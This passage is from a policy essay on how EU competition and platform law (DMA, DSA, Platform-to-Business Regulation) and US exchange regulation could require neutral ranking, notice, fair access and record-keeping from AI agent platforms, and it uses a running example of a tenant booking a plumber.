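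Google may temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has a "consistent body of evidence" of severe and immediate harm to users. Wolters Kluwer objects that nobody has defined how strong the evidence must be and that Google judges the evidence itself. The Commission's account doesn't mention Gemini going through certification, so the final terms will determine whether the same standard applies to Google's own assistant. The program is reasonably narrow, because it leaves six of the 11 features unrestricted. The appeal is the weakest part, because Google appoints the body that hears appeals against its decisions.

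Wolters Kluwer also sees a contradiction with the 2025 decision on Apple, in which the Commission refused to let a gatekeeper decide which outsiders benefit from interoperability. The explanation it considers more likely is that the Commission finds AI agents riskier than the headphones and watches at issue in that case. This distinction seems sound, since a faulty agent could empty a user's bank account. But the greater risk is only a reason to have the agents examined, not to have their largest competitor examine them. An independent body could apply the same criteria.

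The Commission can still correct abuses, since Google must report to it regularly for two years. Outsiders will have more trouble noticing abuses than they would have under the draft, which required Google to supply publishable versions of all its progress reports. The final measures require this automatically only for the last report on each feature. They also prescribe fewer specific programming interfaces and more general outcomes. Showing that a rival assistant performs as well as Gemini takes a developer much more work than testing whether an interface responds.

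### Notice and appeal in European law

European law already meets part of the fifth condition for some suppliers. The Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019 requires an operator that restricts or suspends a business to give its reasons by the time the decision takes effect. An operator that ends the service altogether must give 30 days' notice, except in cases such as repeated violations. The business can also complain to the operator free of charge and ask for mediation, except on small platforms.

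These rights would help a plumber whom a booking site expels over a suspected security problem. The site would have to tell him what the problem is, and he could show, for example, that his software supplier had already fixed it. But the regulation covers only services through which businesses reach consumers under a contract with the operator, which leaves out two common situations on agent platforms. A company that sells agents only to other companies doesn't reach consumers. And if an assistant finds the plumber's card on his own website, he may have no contract with the assistant's operator. In November 2025 the Commission also proposed repealing most of the regulation, arguing that newer laws cover much of the same matter.

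Under the Digital Services Act, a hosting service must give reasons when it removes or demotes something because it is illegal or breaks the service's terms. On larger platforms, the person affected has six months to complain, and the platform may not use software alone to decide the complaint. An independent dispute body can then review the case, but its decision doesn't bind the platform. In Bovens's terms, the supplier gets a forum that can question and judge the operator but has little power to impose consequences.

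The Act does little for a plumber who drops from third place to thirtieth because a new model ranks other plumbers' descriptions higher. Nobody has accused him of breaking a rule, so the operator has no violation to explain, and he may have less protection than if he had been openly accused. It is also unclear how the Act applies to an assistant that composes an answer instead of displaying a list.

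Notice can conflict with security when an explanation would help an attacker. An operator can tell a developer that the agent sent customers' addresses to an unknown server on a certain date without revealing the operator's methods for detecting theft. If even that would endanger an investigation, the operator could give the full evidence to the reviewer and a summary to the developer. An operator should not have to give 30 days' warning before stopping a thief, but it should not permanently remove an agent without giving reasons when a temporary suspension would protect users just as well.

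### Marketplaces for models

The DMA's stronger duties depend on designation. At the end of 2025 the Act covered seven gatekeepers and 23 of their services, according to the European Commission, so it does not cover many of the marketplaces where agent developers find models and customers. In the third recommendation of its July 2026 opinion, the Autorité de la concurrence asks the Commission to consider whether marketplaces that distribute AI models should count as "core platform services", the types of service for which the Act can impose duties. It singles out cloud platforms that rent out models from several companies.

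If the Commission designates more companies for such services, the authority wants developers of agents and models to have guaranteed access and fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory visibility. The proposal addresses developers' dependence on cloud companies, which app-store law largely overlooks. Even an excellent agent can fail if the cloud company that rents its developer a model withdraws the model or shows customers its own agents first. A right of access would have helped Windsurf only if the duty to provide it also bound model suppliers such as Anthropic.

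The authority wants public bodies to try non-binding measures before new rules, and it asks the Commission to continue its investigations into cloud services. Designation would take a while to reach small suppliers. The software company that builds agents for plumbers would gain a more secure place in the cloud marketplace, but the plumbers would still depend on a consumer assistant that the designation doesn't cover.

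## What neutrality can require of an operator that must rank

Even if a marketplace guarantees every plumber a listing, it can put only one first. Sorting by price favors those who charge least, sorting by rating favors established plumbers, and alphabetical order favors those whose names start with A. Randomizing the order for each request would favor nobody in the long run, but it would hardly help a tenant with a leaking tap. Since every ranking treats options unequally, an operator can be neutral only toward particular properties. A neutrality rule specifies which properties the operator must ignore when ranking, such as who owns an agent.

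To choose those properties, the operator has to judge what the ranking is for. A rule that ignored price would be neutral between cheap and expensive plumbers, but most tenants would strongly dislike it.

### Four senses of neutrality

Equal carriage means the operator passes on every agent's messages on the same terms, without delaying, shortening or dropping some of them. It resembles net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. It suits a protocol or a message relay, but it doesn't determine the order of a list.

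An operator that avoids self-preferencing treats its own agents no better than comparable agents from other providers. It may still rank agents by any criterion other than ownership, and it may even sell the top position.

A ban on undisclosed payment for position allows such sales as long as the operator labels them.

Fidelity means ranking by the user's stated aims. It requires the operator to be partial to the user, as a lawyer is to a client, so some people wouldn't call it neutrality. It belongs here because an operator accused of bias can answer that it ranks by what users want.

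These demands can conflict. Suppose the tenant asks for no more than three offers, cheapest first. The tenant also has a subscription with the assistant's maker and wants the maker's plumbing firm, Homefix, to get the job if its quote is within €10 of the lowest. Ten plumbers reply. An independent firm quotes €120, Homefix quotes €128, and a third firm quotes €145 and pays for a labeled spot at the top of the list.

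Under equal carriage, the tenant would receive all ten offers instead of three. The disclosure rule allows the €145 offer to be listed first, although the tenant asked for the cheapest. Homefix comes first under fidelity, but the €120 offer comes first under a strict ban on self-preferencing, because the only reason to prefer Homefix is who owns it.

The tenant's instruction should take priority, since the tenant pays for the repair and knows what the subscription is worth. But operators can create such instructions themselves. If the assistant's setup screen has "prefer our trusted services" ticked by default, many users will leave it ticked, and the operator can then cite this as their preference. An instruction about ownership should therefore count only if the user gave it unprompted.

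Fidelity can't replace the ban on self-preferencing either. If Homefix and an independent firm both offer Thursday for €120, the tenant loses nothing whichever is ranked first. An operator that broke every tie in its own favor could take a large share of the work without leaving any user worse off.

### The swap test

Compliance with the ban on self-preferencing can be tested with two agents, X and Y, that are identical except that X belongs to the operator and Y to an outsider. If the ranking is run again with only the ownership labels swapped, X and Y should keep their places. Researchers test employers for discrimination in a similar way, by sending them matching job applications under different names.

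A language model may answer the same request differently each time, so a tester has to compare frequencies:

D = P(X first | X has the operator's label) − P(X first | Y has the operator's label)

If the ranking is neutral toward ownership, D is zero. Suppose the system puts X first in 560 of 1,000 requests when X has the operator's label, and in 440 of 1,000 when Y has it. D is then 0.12. With samples of this size, chance alone would seldom produce a difference above about 0.04. D is again Dahl's measure of power, with the label as the action. The tester also has to shuffle the order in which the system reads the two agents, because many models favor whichever comes first.

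A ranking system that never receives ownership labels passes this test, but it may still favor the operator through properties correlated with ownership. So it is also necessary to check, for each property on which the operator's agents do better, whether it benefits the user and whether an outsider could acquire it on the same terms. A property that doesn't benefit the user shouldn't count. The ranking may use one that does, even if outsiders can't acquire it, but the complaint is then about their access to that property.

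Homefix's integrated agent answers in one second because it reads the operator's systems directly, while outside agents take eight because they go through a public interface. Seven seconds make no difference to a tenant booking an appointment for Thursday, so the ranking should give speed almost no weight. Speed does matter to someone trying to buy the last ticket to a concert, and a ranking that ignored it would serve that person badly. If outside agents are slow because the operator keeps the fast connection for itself, the operator should open that connection to them, as Google must do for rival assistants on Android. An outside developer whose own server is slow has no grounds for complaint.

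**Quality scores from the operator's own traffic.** Rating systems commonly pull small samples toward the average, because a dozen excellent reviews may come from friends. One such formula is

score = (n × r + k × m) / (n + k)

where n is the number of completed jobs, r their average rating, m the average for all plumbers, and k a constant that sets how much evidence a newcomer needs. Let m be 4.0 and k be 50. Homefix, with 20,000 jobs rated 4.6 on average, scores just under 4.6. A newcomer with 12 jobs rated 4.9 scores 4.17. If the newcomer keeps its average, it needs 100 jobs to overtake Homefix. From the bottom of the list, at one job a month, that takes more than seven years.

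The formula is sensible and treats every owner alike, but the operator's earlier rankings produced the 20,000 jobs, so any past favoritism carries over into a score that looks objective. An operator could reduce the problem by accepting ratings from other platforms, or by giving a small share of requests to qualified newcomers at random. But outside ratings are easier to fake, and random assignment would give a few tenants a plumber nobody has tried. I don't expect a perfect solution, but a newcomer should at least be able to gather evidence at a reasonable speed.

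**A safety rating that fits the operator's design.** The operator gives points to agents that confirm payments through its own pop-up window. An outside agent that confirms them by text message loses points, even if it prevents just as many unwanted payments. The rating doesn't mention ownership, but it favors agents that resemble the operator's product. A tester can adapt the swap by exchanging two agents' designs while keeping their safety records equal. If the rating changes, it measures design rather than safety. The pop-up may be safer, and the operator is best placed to show this because it has the fraud figures.

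### The ban on self-preferencing

Article 6(5) of the DMA is the strictest European rule on ranking. It bars a gatekeeper from ranking its own services or products more favorably than similar ones from others, and it requires the conditions for ranking to be transparent, fair and non-discriminatory. The Act's definition of ranking explicitly covers virtual assistants and includes cases where the operator presents only one result.

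The Commission applied this ban to Google on July 23, 2026. According to *Case DMA.100193* (European Commission, 2026), Google Search favors other services of its owner, Alphabet, including those for comparison shopping, flights, trains and lodging. *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026) reports a fine of €460 million, or 0.13 percent of Alphabet's turnover, for a breach that began in March 2024. The Act allows fines of up to 10 percent. *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a fine over Google Play the same day brought the total to €890 million, Google's first penalty under the Act.

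A position that only the operator's own service can occupy fails the swap test, because an identical outside service would get the position if it carried the operator's label. The finding does not include AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's models write above the search results. The Act's broad definition of ranking suggests that a sentence recommending Google's flight service in one of these summaries is ranking too, but the July decision doesn't settle this.

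An operator might escape both the ban and the test by building the service into its assistant. If the assistant compares flights itself, the operator can say that it has no separate flight service to favor. The Commission treated Google's flight and lodging services as distinct from its search engine. That distinction will be harder to draw for an assistant whose appeal is that it does everything in one conversation.

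### Disclosure, choice and systemic risk

Most other European rules leave the operator free to rank as it likes, but require it to explain itself or offer an alternative.

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires an online platform to state in its terms the "main parameters" of its recommender system, the software that suggests items or decides their order. The platform has to name the most significant criteria and give reasons for their relative importance. If it offers several ways of ranking, users must be able to switch between them easily. Article 38 requires very large platforms and search engines to offer at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling. The tenant could then ask for a plumber without the assistant drawing on past purchases or guesses about income. This option protects privacy and makes personalized diversion harder, but Homefix could still come first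 for everybody.

Articles 34 and 35 require the same very large services to assess and reduce systemic risks. The assessment covers the design of ranking systems and its effects on matters such as elections, public health and fundamental rights. A plumber's fall from third to thirtieth place is hardly a systemic risk. The tenant has a better argument that the risk is systemic, because those rights include consumer protection and an assistant that steers people toward worse offers would affect millions of consumers.

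For suppliers, the Platform-to-Business Regulation is more useful. Article 5 requires intermediaries and search engines to tell businesses the main parameters of their rankings and whether businesses can pay to influence their position. Article 7 requires them to describe any advantage they give their own services. Neither article forbids such an advantage, but a plumber who knows that Homefix gets preferential treatment can decide how much effort to put into the platform and show the platform's disclosure to a competition authority.

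These articles may be repealed or changed, because the Commission wants to repeal most of the regulation as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU law. The national governments have been more cautious. A May draft would keep the articles on ranking and differentiated treatment (Council of the EU, *EU Council Omnibus Third Compromise text May 27 2026*, 2026). In June the presidency kept that compromise and added a review every three years (Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital)*, 2026). The governments settled their negotiating position on October 21 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but Parliament still had no position four days later (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). The regulation therefore still applies in December 2026.

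Repeal would also affect the DMA. Göhsl (2026), in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*, points out that the DMA takes its definitions of online intermediation services and search engines from the P2B Regulation. Legislators would have to replace those definitions, and Göhsl urges them to cover AI services when they do. The May draft would weaken that argument because it also keeps selected definitions.

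### Which agent platforms the rules reach

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA). The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's search function averaged 120.4 million in the six months to September 2025, and by the time of the designation the figure was 159.1 million. According to *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU digital rulebook* (Brandstätter and Tar, 2026), ChatGPT was the first standalone AI service the Commission supervised directly under the DSA. *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, counts 28 very large services in all.

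OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. As of December 2026, ChatGPT is therefore designated, but these duties have not begun.

| Rule | Main duty | Status of ChatGPT in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 27 | Disclose main parameters and options | Unclear, because the article addresses online platforms |
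| DSA, Article 38 | Offer a ranking without profiling | Applies from January 2027 |
| DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Apply from January 2027 |
| Platform-to-Business Regulation, Articles 5 and 7 | Disclose ranking criteria, paid influence and advantages for own services | Probably apply to its search function |
| DMA, Article 6(5) | No self-preferencing in ranking | Does not apply without a gatekeeper designation |

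Article 27 binds online platforms, so it may not apply to ChatGPT, which the Commission has classified as a search engine. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that ChatGPT is both, because users can also publish custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose. On that view, OpenAI would have to explain at least how it ranks custom GPTs, the part of ChatGPT closest to an agent marketplace.

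The ranking rule in the Platform-to-Business Regulation, by contrast, explicitly covers search engines of any size, even if they have no contract with the businesses they rank. The regulation defines a search engine in nearly the same words as the DSA. A plumber whom ChatGPT finds through his website may therefore already have a right to know ChatGPT's main ranking criteria. The Commission's argument that newer laws make the regulation redundant seems wrong for search engines below the DSA's top tier.

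It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because many conversations involve no web search. Lorente and Gardhouse cite a figure of 46 percent for the share of queries that use it. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", which OpenAI would have to include in its risk assessment. The same reasoning could extend to booking the plumber through a connected tool, the step that matters most to him. ChatGPT doesn't search "in principle, all websites" when it does this, as the legal definition requires, but it still chooses among suppliers.

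The DMA is further from applying. Its category of intermediation services requires the platform to have contracts with both the consumer and the business, and Göhsl notes that a shopping agent can buy from a retailer's website without any contract between its maker and the retailer. Virtual assistants are a separate category in the Act, but none of the 23 services designated at the end of 2025 belonged to it. Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that ChatGPT might instead become a gatekeeper as a search engine. The Act presumes gatekeeper status only after a service has met the user thresholds for three financial years. ChatGPT's search function launched in October 2024, so the presumption could hardly apply before 2028, though the Commission can designate a company earlier after a market investigation.

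Among other agent platforms, a public marketplace for agents probably counts as an online platform, so Article 27 applies unless the operator is a small company. An orchestrator that a firm runs for its own staff falls outside all these rules. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith et al., 2026), a survey of the laws that agents can trigger, cites the DSA for customer service agents only if they work on a platform. A plumber who puts an agent on his own website therefore takes on no duties under the DSA.

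### Main parameters when a language model ranks

In an ordinary ranking formula, an operator might give relevance a weight of 0.5, rating 0.3 and distance 0.2, and it can publish those weights. A language model that reads ten agent cards and names a plumber has no such list. (Engineers do call the numbers inside a model its parameters, but publishing billions of them would explain nothing to a plumber.)

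The operator could publish the model's instructions, for example "prefer verified plumbers with good reviews". That would honestly disclose what the operator wanted, but the model may not follow them. In the shopping experiments, models told to ignore position still favored certain positions. Asking the model for its reasons is worse, because those reasons can contradict its decision, as the experiment on biased answers found.

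Measurement is more reliable, and the operator can run experiments like the researchers' on its own ranking. Suppose a plumber normally gets 20 percent of the jobs in such a test. Cutting the price by a tenth raises this to 24 percent, adding half a star to the rating raises it to 25 percent, and moving the plumber's card to the top of the text the model reads raises it to 33 percent. Position would then be the most significant criterion, although nobody chose it. Article 27 requires disclosure of the criteria that are "most significant in determining" what users see, so on a natural reading the operator would have to name position or, preferably, correct the bias.

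Even good measurements leave gaps, as the *BiasBusters* results showed, and they can become obsolete when the model is updated. An operator would need to repeat the tests with each new model and say how much of the ranking it can't explain.

The steps before the model reads anything are easier to describe. An assistant may search one registry, drop every plumber without online payment, and pass only the ten closest matches to the model. Those steps alone exclude the eleventh-closest match. A useful disclosure would list the steps in order and then give the measured effects for the model's final choice.

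Operators object that disclosure invites manipulation. The Platform-to-Business Regulation partly accommodates this concern by not requiring them to reveal details that would let businesses deceive consumers. If an operator announced that the word "certified" raises a plumber's chances, plumbers would soon add it to their cards. The objection is much weaker for criteria that are hard to fake, such as completed jobs or a binding price. If a plumber lowers his price to rank higher, the tenant benefits. And if a single word has a large effect, the operator should fix the ranking instead of keeping the flaw secret.

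### Advertising in assistants

Advertising tests both the disclosure rule and fidelity. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in early 2026 and promised to label them, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence the answers. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that a few weeks before the August designation, OpenAI announced that advertisers would be able to place ads in ChatGPT across Europe. From January, OpenAI will have to include its advertising system in its risk assessment and, under Article 39 of the DSA, publish a searchable record of its ads. Separately, EU consumer law bans services of any size from hiding that a higher rank in search results was paid for.

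Anthropic announced in February 2026 that Claude would stay free of ads and that advertisers would not influence its answers. Perplexity, which had sold sponsored follow-up questions, was moving away from advertising at about the same time. The argument against ads is that people tell an assistant more than they type into a search box and have more trouble seeing whether somebody has paid for part of the answer. OpenAI argues that ads pay for free access. That helps people who can't afford a subscription. An operator that refuses ads isn't necessarily neutral in other ways, since it can still take commissions or favor its own services.

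A separate, labeled ad works as long as a person is looking at the screen. When the assistant books the plumber by itself, there may be no screen, and an ad can succeed only by changing what the assistant does. The label then has to reach both the software that makes the choice and the tenant who later reads "I booked you a plumber". Agents are slightly less likely to choose options with such labels, so advertisers also have a reason to avoid them.

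An auditor can check whether answers and ads are separate by keeping the request the same, changing which plumber pays, and seeing whether anything except the labeled ad changes. This would catch a direct sale of recommendations, but not a slower kind of influence. A tenant who learns that a leaking tap only needs a new washer has no reason to click on a plumber's ad, so an operator that depends on income from such clicks gains if its assistant suggests a plumber a little too readily, whichever plumber pays. Comparing the free version with an ad-free subscription might reveal this, if both run on the same model. If the free version recommends a plumber more often for the same leaking tap, the operator should explain the difference.

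## What exchange regulation would ask of agent platforms

A company that ranks plumbers and also owns a plumbing business has a conflict of interest that is common in stock markets. A large American broker may run a trading venue, handle customers' orders and trade for its own account in the same shares on the same day. Securities law mostly allows this but imposes duties on whoever runs the venue or handles the orders. Regulators have also punished venue operators that secretly traded against their customers.

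### The duties of venues and brokers

Under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, an American exchange must file proposed rule changes with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which publishes them for comment and can reject them. Changes to fees usually take effect on filing, though the SEC can suspend them within 60 days. The Act also forbids exchange rules that discriminate unfairly between customers, companies or brokers. The SEC can grant exemptions from both duties, but only Congress can repeal them. If Slack had been an exchange, it would have had to file and defend its May 2025 restrictions on outside apps before applying them.

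An alternative trading system (ATS) matches buyers and sellers without registering as an exchange. Many are dark pools, which don't display orders before a trade. A small ATS can largely choose its customers. According to the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Rule 301(b)(5) under Regulation ATS*, a duty of fair access begins when the system exceeds 5 percent of average daily trading in a stock in at least four of the preceding six months. It must then have written admission standards and apply them fairly. The SEC's *Supporting Statement* (2024) adds that the system must keep a record of everyone it admits. The threshold was originally 20 percent, according to Markets Media. The SEC (2020) proposed extending fair access to large systems that trade government bonds, but it withdrew a later version of the plan in June 2025.

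Exchanges and the largest ATSs also need resilient systems. Sapinover's *Fair Access and Systems Compliance* lists the main obligations: written policies on capacity and security, a review at least once a year, prompt notice to the SEC of serious problems, and recovery tests that include the system's customers. In June 2025, the SEC also withdrew a proposal to extend these rules to more firms, but it left the existing rules in force.

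Every alternative trading system (ATS) must keep records of its subscribers, daily summaries of trading, and orders in time sequence, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Extends Oversight on Alternative Trading Systems* (2025). The burden is modest, at 43 hours a year for each of 111 systems, and the records must be kept for at least three years (PolicyRisk, *Trading Platforms Must Keep Snitching to SEC, No Changes*, 2026). In March 2026 the SEC asked to continue the requirement unchanged.

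Brokers owe their customers best execution, which means they must use reasonable diligence to find the best market for an order so that the customer gets as favorable a price as conditions allow. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that regulates brokers, sets the detailed rule. The SEC proposed its own rule in 2022 and withdrew it in June 2025. FINRA now plans to "modernize best execution guidance", according to Bloomberg's *SEC Proposes Eliminating Equities Trade-Through Rule* (2026).

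On June 11, 2026, the SEC proposed abolishing a related protection, Rule 611, which keeps trading venues from executing an order at a worse price than one publicly displayed elsewhere. It also proposed abolishing restrictions on quotes that match or overlap another venue's. Sidley's *SEC Proposes Rescission of the Order Protection Rule* (2026) gives August 17 as the deadline for comments, after which the SEC would have to vote again. According to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026), the SEC argues, among other things, that traders now have sophisticated technology for routing orders. Jones Day's *From Rigid Routing to Best Execution* (2026) says that the rule encouraged new exchanges to open, made it more expensive to connect to them all, and scattered trading among them. Without the rule, investors would depend more on their brokers' diligence.

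Jones Day also reports that off-exchange trading has regularly exceeded 50 percent of volume since the end of 2024. When the share was 40 percent, an executive at Citadel complained to Markets Media that exchanges were open to anyone but dark pools were not. The growth doesn't prove that lighter rules attracted the trades, but it suggests a risk for agent platforms. If a fair-access duty covered public marketplaces but not the private lists from which assistants pick suppliers, operators would have a reason to prefer private lists.

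### What three dark pools told their customers

Pipeline Trading Systems ran a dark pool for investors with large orders. It advertised that these investors would trade with one another, safe from firms that try to profit from knowing a large order is coming. But a trading firm owned by Pipeline's parent company filled the vast majority of the orders. The SEC found that this affiliate tried to predict what customers wanted and traded the same shares elsewhere before filling their orders. In October 2011, Pipeline agreed to pay $1 million and two executives agreed to pay $100,000 each, without admitting or denying the findings.

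The broker ITG described itself as an agency-only firm, meaning it traded for its customers and not for itself. But in 2010 and 2011 it ran a secret trading desk, Project Omega, which could see live information about customers' orders. Omega traded about 1.3 billion shares, 262 million of them with unsuspecting subscribers to ITG's own dark pool. ITG admitted wrongdoing in August 2015 and agreed to pay $20.3 million.

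Barclays misled customers about how it policed its dark pool. It offered them a service that graded traders in the pool by how aggressively they behaved, so that a customer such as a pension fund could avoid the most aggressive ones. Barclays said it used this tool to police the pool, but it overrode some of the grades, moving aggressive traders into safer categories, and didn't monitor trading as continuously as it had claimed. New York's attorney general sued Barclays in June 2014, citing internal emails and statements from former employees. In January 2016 Barclays admitted breaking securities laws and paid $70 million, half to the SEC and half to New York.

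Customers would have had trouble discovering any of this themselves, because they could see their own trades but not who was on the other side or what the operator's staff knew. In the Barclays case, insiders and emails supplied the missing evidence. At Pipeline and ITG, the SEC, which can demand a broker's records, had to establish who had traded with whom. A plumber on an agent platform is in a similar position to those customers, but no agency routinely holds comparable powers over the operator's routing records.

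The ITG settlement also gives a rough idea of how likely detection has to be to deter misconduct. Of the $20.3 million settlement, about $2.1 million was Omega's trading gains, which ITG had to give up. A company that expected to gain $2.1 million and to pay $20.3 million if caught would expect to lose money only if the chance of being caught exceeded about 10 percent. Lost customers and reputation make the real threshold lower. Large penalties therefore can't replace inspections if operators think they are very unlikely to be caught.

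In these cases, the SEC objected to false descriptions and the misuse of customers' information. Owning a dark pool and trading in it remained legal. Since 2019, dark pools for listed stocks have had to publish a form that describes how they work, whether the operator trades there, and who can see the orders. ITG could have run a trading desk openly if it had kept customers' orders from the desk. Under the same approach, an agent platform could own Homefix, the plumbing firm from the ranking examples, but it would have to tell the other plumbers and keep their quotes from Homefix.

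### Google's advertising exchange

When somebody opens a news site, an auction often decides which ads appear. The publisher offers the space through a program called an ad server, advertisers bid through buying tools, and an ad exchange brings the two sides together. Google owns leading products at all three stages: the ad server DoubleClick for Publishers (DFP), the buying tools Google Ads and DV360, and the exchange AdX.

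Srinivasan's *Why Google Dominates Advertising Markets* (2019; published in a law review in 2020) argues that Google prospered through conduct that lawmakers prohibit in stock trading. Google's exchange gave Google's own intermediaries better information and faster connections, and those intermediaries steered orders back to Google. The article proposes borrowing three principles from securities law: fair access to data and speed, management of intermediaries' conflicts of interest, and disclosure of trades. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's summary, *Google Monopolizes Ad Markets Through Conduct Lawmakers Prohibit*, compares Google to a New York Stock Exchange whose operator also owned Goldman Sachs, with no formal rules on the resulting conflicts of interest.

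ICLE objects that securities law permits much of this. About half of all stock trades take place on venues that brokers own. If a customer asks Goldman Sachs for a share, Goldman may buy it on a public exchange, use its own venue, or sell the customer a share it already holds. ICLE made this point against the AMERICA Act, a bill that would have banned Google from acting as a broker on its own exchange. It is a good answer to the claim that stock markets forbid such combinations, but it matters less to a proposal only to manage the conflict. A broker that sells its own shares to a customer still owes best execution, and anyone can compare the price with public quotes. Advertisers had no benchmark as good as those quotes, and the tenant with the leaking tap doesn't have one either.

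In September 2025 the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion after finding that it had abused its dominance in ad servers and buying tools since at least 2014 (*Commission fines Google €2.95 billion over abusive practices in online advertising technology*, 2025). Google's ad server gave its ad exchange, AdX, advance notice of the best competing bid it had to beat. Google Ads also largely avoided rival exchanges when placing bids.

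An agent platform could easily copy the first practice. If an independent plumber quotes €120 and the platform shows that quote to Homefix before the deadline, Homefix can take the job for €119.99. The tenant saves a cent, but independent plumbers gain little from quoting low if Homefix can always go slightly lower. Once they realize this, they may stop quoting, and Homefix will then have little reason to keep its own price down.

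In April 2025, a US federal court found that Google had illegally monopolized the markets for ad servers and ad exchanges and had tied the two products together, but it rejected the claim about advertisers' buying tools. The government wanted Google to sell its exchange, AdX, and give up control of the ad server. *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Judge Leonie Brinkema refused to order this on September 2, 2026, in a two-page order that gave the parties 30 days to submit a joint final judgment. Her full opinion, released two weeks later, called a breakup "neither realistic nor needed".

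The remedies she chose resemble parts of exchange regulation. Kirkwood (2026), in *Can the EU Still Break Up Google?*, explains that Google must connect its products to Prebid, open-source software that lets publishers offer their ad space to several exchanges at once. Google must also let publishers take their data to rival ad servers. It may not bring back the feature that let it see competitors' bids before making its own, and Google Ads may not favor Google's own tools when it bids for ordinary display ads on other companies' websites. Google also agreed to disclose how its auctions work, according to the Department of Justice (2026).

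Whether this will be enough depends largely on supervision. Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies*, calls the remedies a good first step but notes that they last six years instead of the 15 the government wanted, leave out DV360, and contain almost no protection against retaliation. The government had presented evidence that whenever Google dropped one way of favoring itself, it found another. Conduct rules usually have this weakness, because banning one kind of favoritism leaves the company with the same reason to look for others. A court-appointed monitor and a technical committee are supposed to watch for this.

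A sale would remove the incentive, but it has drawbacks. Judge Brinkema thought separating the products would be too complex and criticized the government for not having found a buyer. Montoya reports that the judge also thought AI might threaten the stability of web advertising. Agent platform operators could make the same arguments, since their products are closely integrated and their market is changing even faster.

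The Commission has yet to decide on its own remedy. In 2025 it took the preliminary view that only the sale of part of Google's services would end the conflicts of interest. Constantin (2026), in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*, contrasts this with the largely behavioral outcomes of three American antitrust cases against Google. But EU law allows a structural remedy only if no behavioral remedy would be equally effective, or if an equally effective behavioral remedy would burden the company more. If the American measures work, the Commission will find a forced sale harder to justify. The campaign group Check My Ads considered a forced sale unlikely in October, and *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that the group thought no decision was imminent.

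### Which duties would carry over

Exchange rules rely on features of stock markets that agent platforms lack. A company's shares of the same class are identical, so a buyer cares mainly about the price, speed and certainty of the trade. By contrast, plumbers' repairs can differ greatly in quality, and a tenant may care more about having the repair done on Thursday morning than about saving €10.

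Stock markets also have a common record of prices, which rules helped to create. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2007), for example, an ATS that reaches the 5 percent threshold in a stock and shows its orders to anyone outside its own staff must send its best prices for that stock to an exchange or similar body, which includes them in the public quotes. On an agent platform, by contrast, a plumber's quote for a leaking tap normally reaches only the assistant that requested it. The table shows what each duty could become on an agent platform and what gets in the way.

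| Duty in stock markets | Version for an agent platform | Where the analogy fails |
|---|---|---|
| File rule changes with the regulator | Announce and file changes to admission, ranking and fees before they apply | A new model can change the ranking while the written rules stay the same, and no regulator currently receives such filings |
| No unfair discrimination | Give comparable agents the same terms, including the operator's own | Services aren't standardized, so the parties will dispute which agents are comparable |
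| Fair access above a volume threshold | Written admission standards and records of decisions on large platforms | There is no agreed total against which to measure a platform's share, and an admitted agent may still get no work |
| Resilient systems | Backups, recovery tests and notice of serious failures | The tests detect a service that is down, but not one that is running and choosing badly |
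| Records of orders | A timed log of requests, offers, what the user's agent saw and what it chose | A conversation reveals more about a person than an order for shares |
| Protection of customers' trading information | Keep rivals' quotes from the operator's own agents | The orchestrator has to read the quotes in order to compare them |
| Best execution | Reasonable diligence in finding the best offer for the user | Price isn't the only criterion, and no common record shows the offers the assistant missed |

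The threshold for fair access would cause the most argument. Suppose 10,000 tenants and homeowners in a city book a plumber each month, 600 of them through one assistant. Its 6 percent share would put it over the threshold, so it would have to admit plumbers on fair terms. But if the law counted all home repairs, and there were 60,000 of those, the same 600 bookings would be 1 percent and the assistant would have no such duty. Stock trades are already sorted by stock, but a regulator would have to define the categories of service itself. It could avoid the problem by counting a platform's total users, as the Digital Services Act does, or its total bookings, but a platform that dominated a small trade might then escape the requirement.

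Best execution is the most attractive duty for users and the hardest to test. If a broker buys a share for $50.02 while the public quote is $50.00, the customer has lost two cents, and the broker must explain why. If an assistant books a plumber for €130 on Thursday instead of one for €118 on Friday evening, the choice may be good or bad, depending on the tenant. If the assistant recorded the tenant's priorities before searching, an examiner could check whether it followed them in choosing among the offers it received.

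But the record wouldn't include plumbers who were never asked for a quote. A public register of quotes would help, but it would also make it easier for plumbers to copy each other's prices or agree on them. Quotes for individual repairs could also reveal who needs which repairs. Publishing standard prices, such as the cost of a visit and an hourly rate, would avoid the privacy problem but not the risk of collusion.

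Best execution protects the user and helps plumbers only indirectly, like the duty of loyalty that Sally Hubbard proposes for AI agents. Best execution therefore can't replace fair access, but a law could impose both, as securities law does.

The duties on records, rule changes and rivals' quotes need the least adaptation, because none of them requires knowing which plumber is best. Record-keeping is also the cheapest duty to start with. An agent platform already processes most of the information, and the burden on alternative trading systems suggests that keeping it need not be expensive, though protecting personal conversations would add to the cost.

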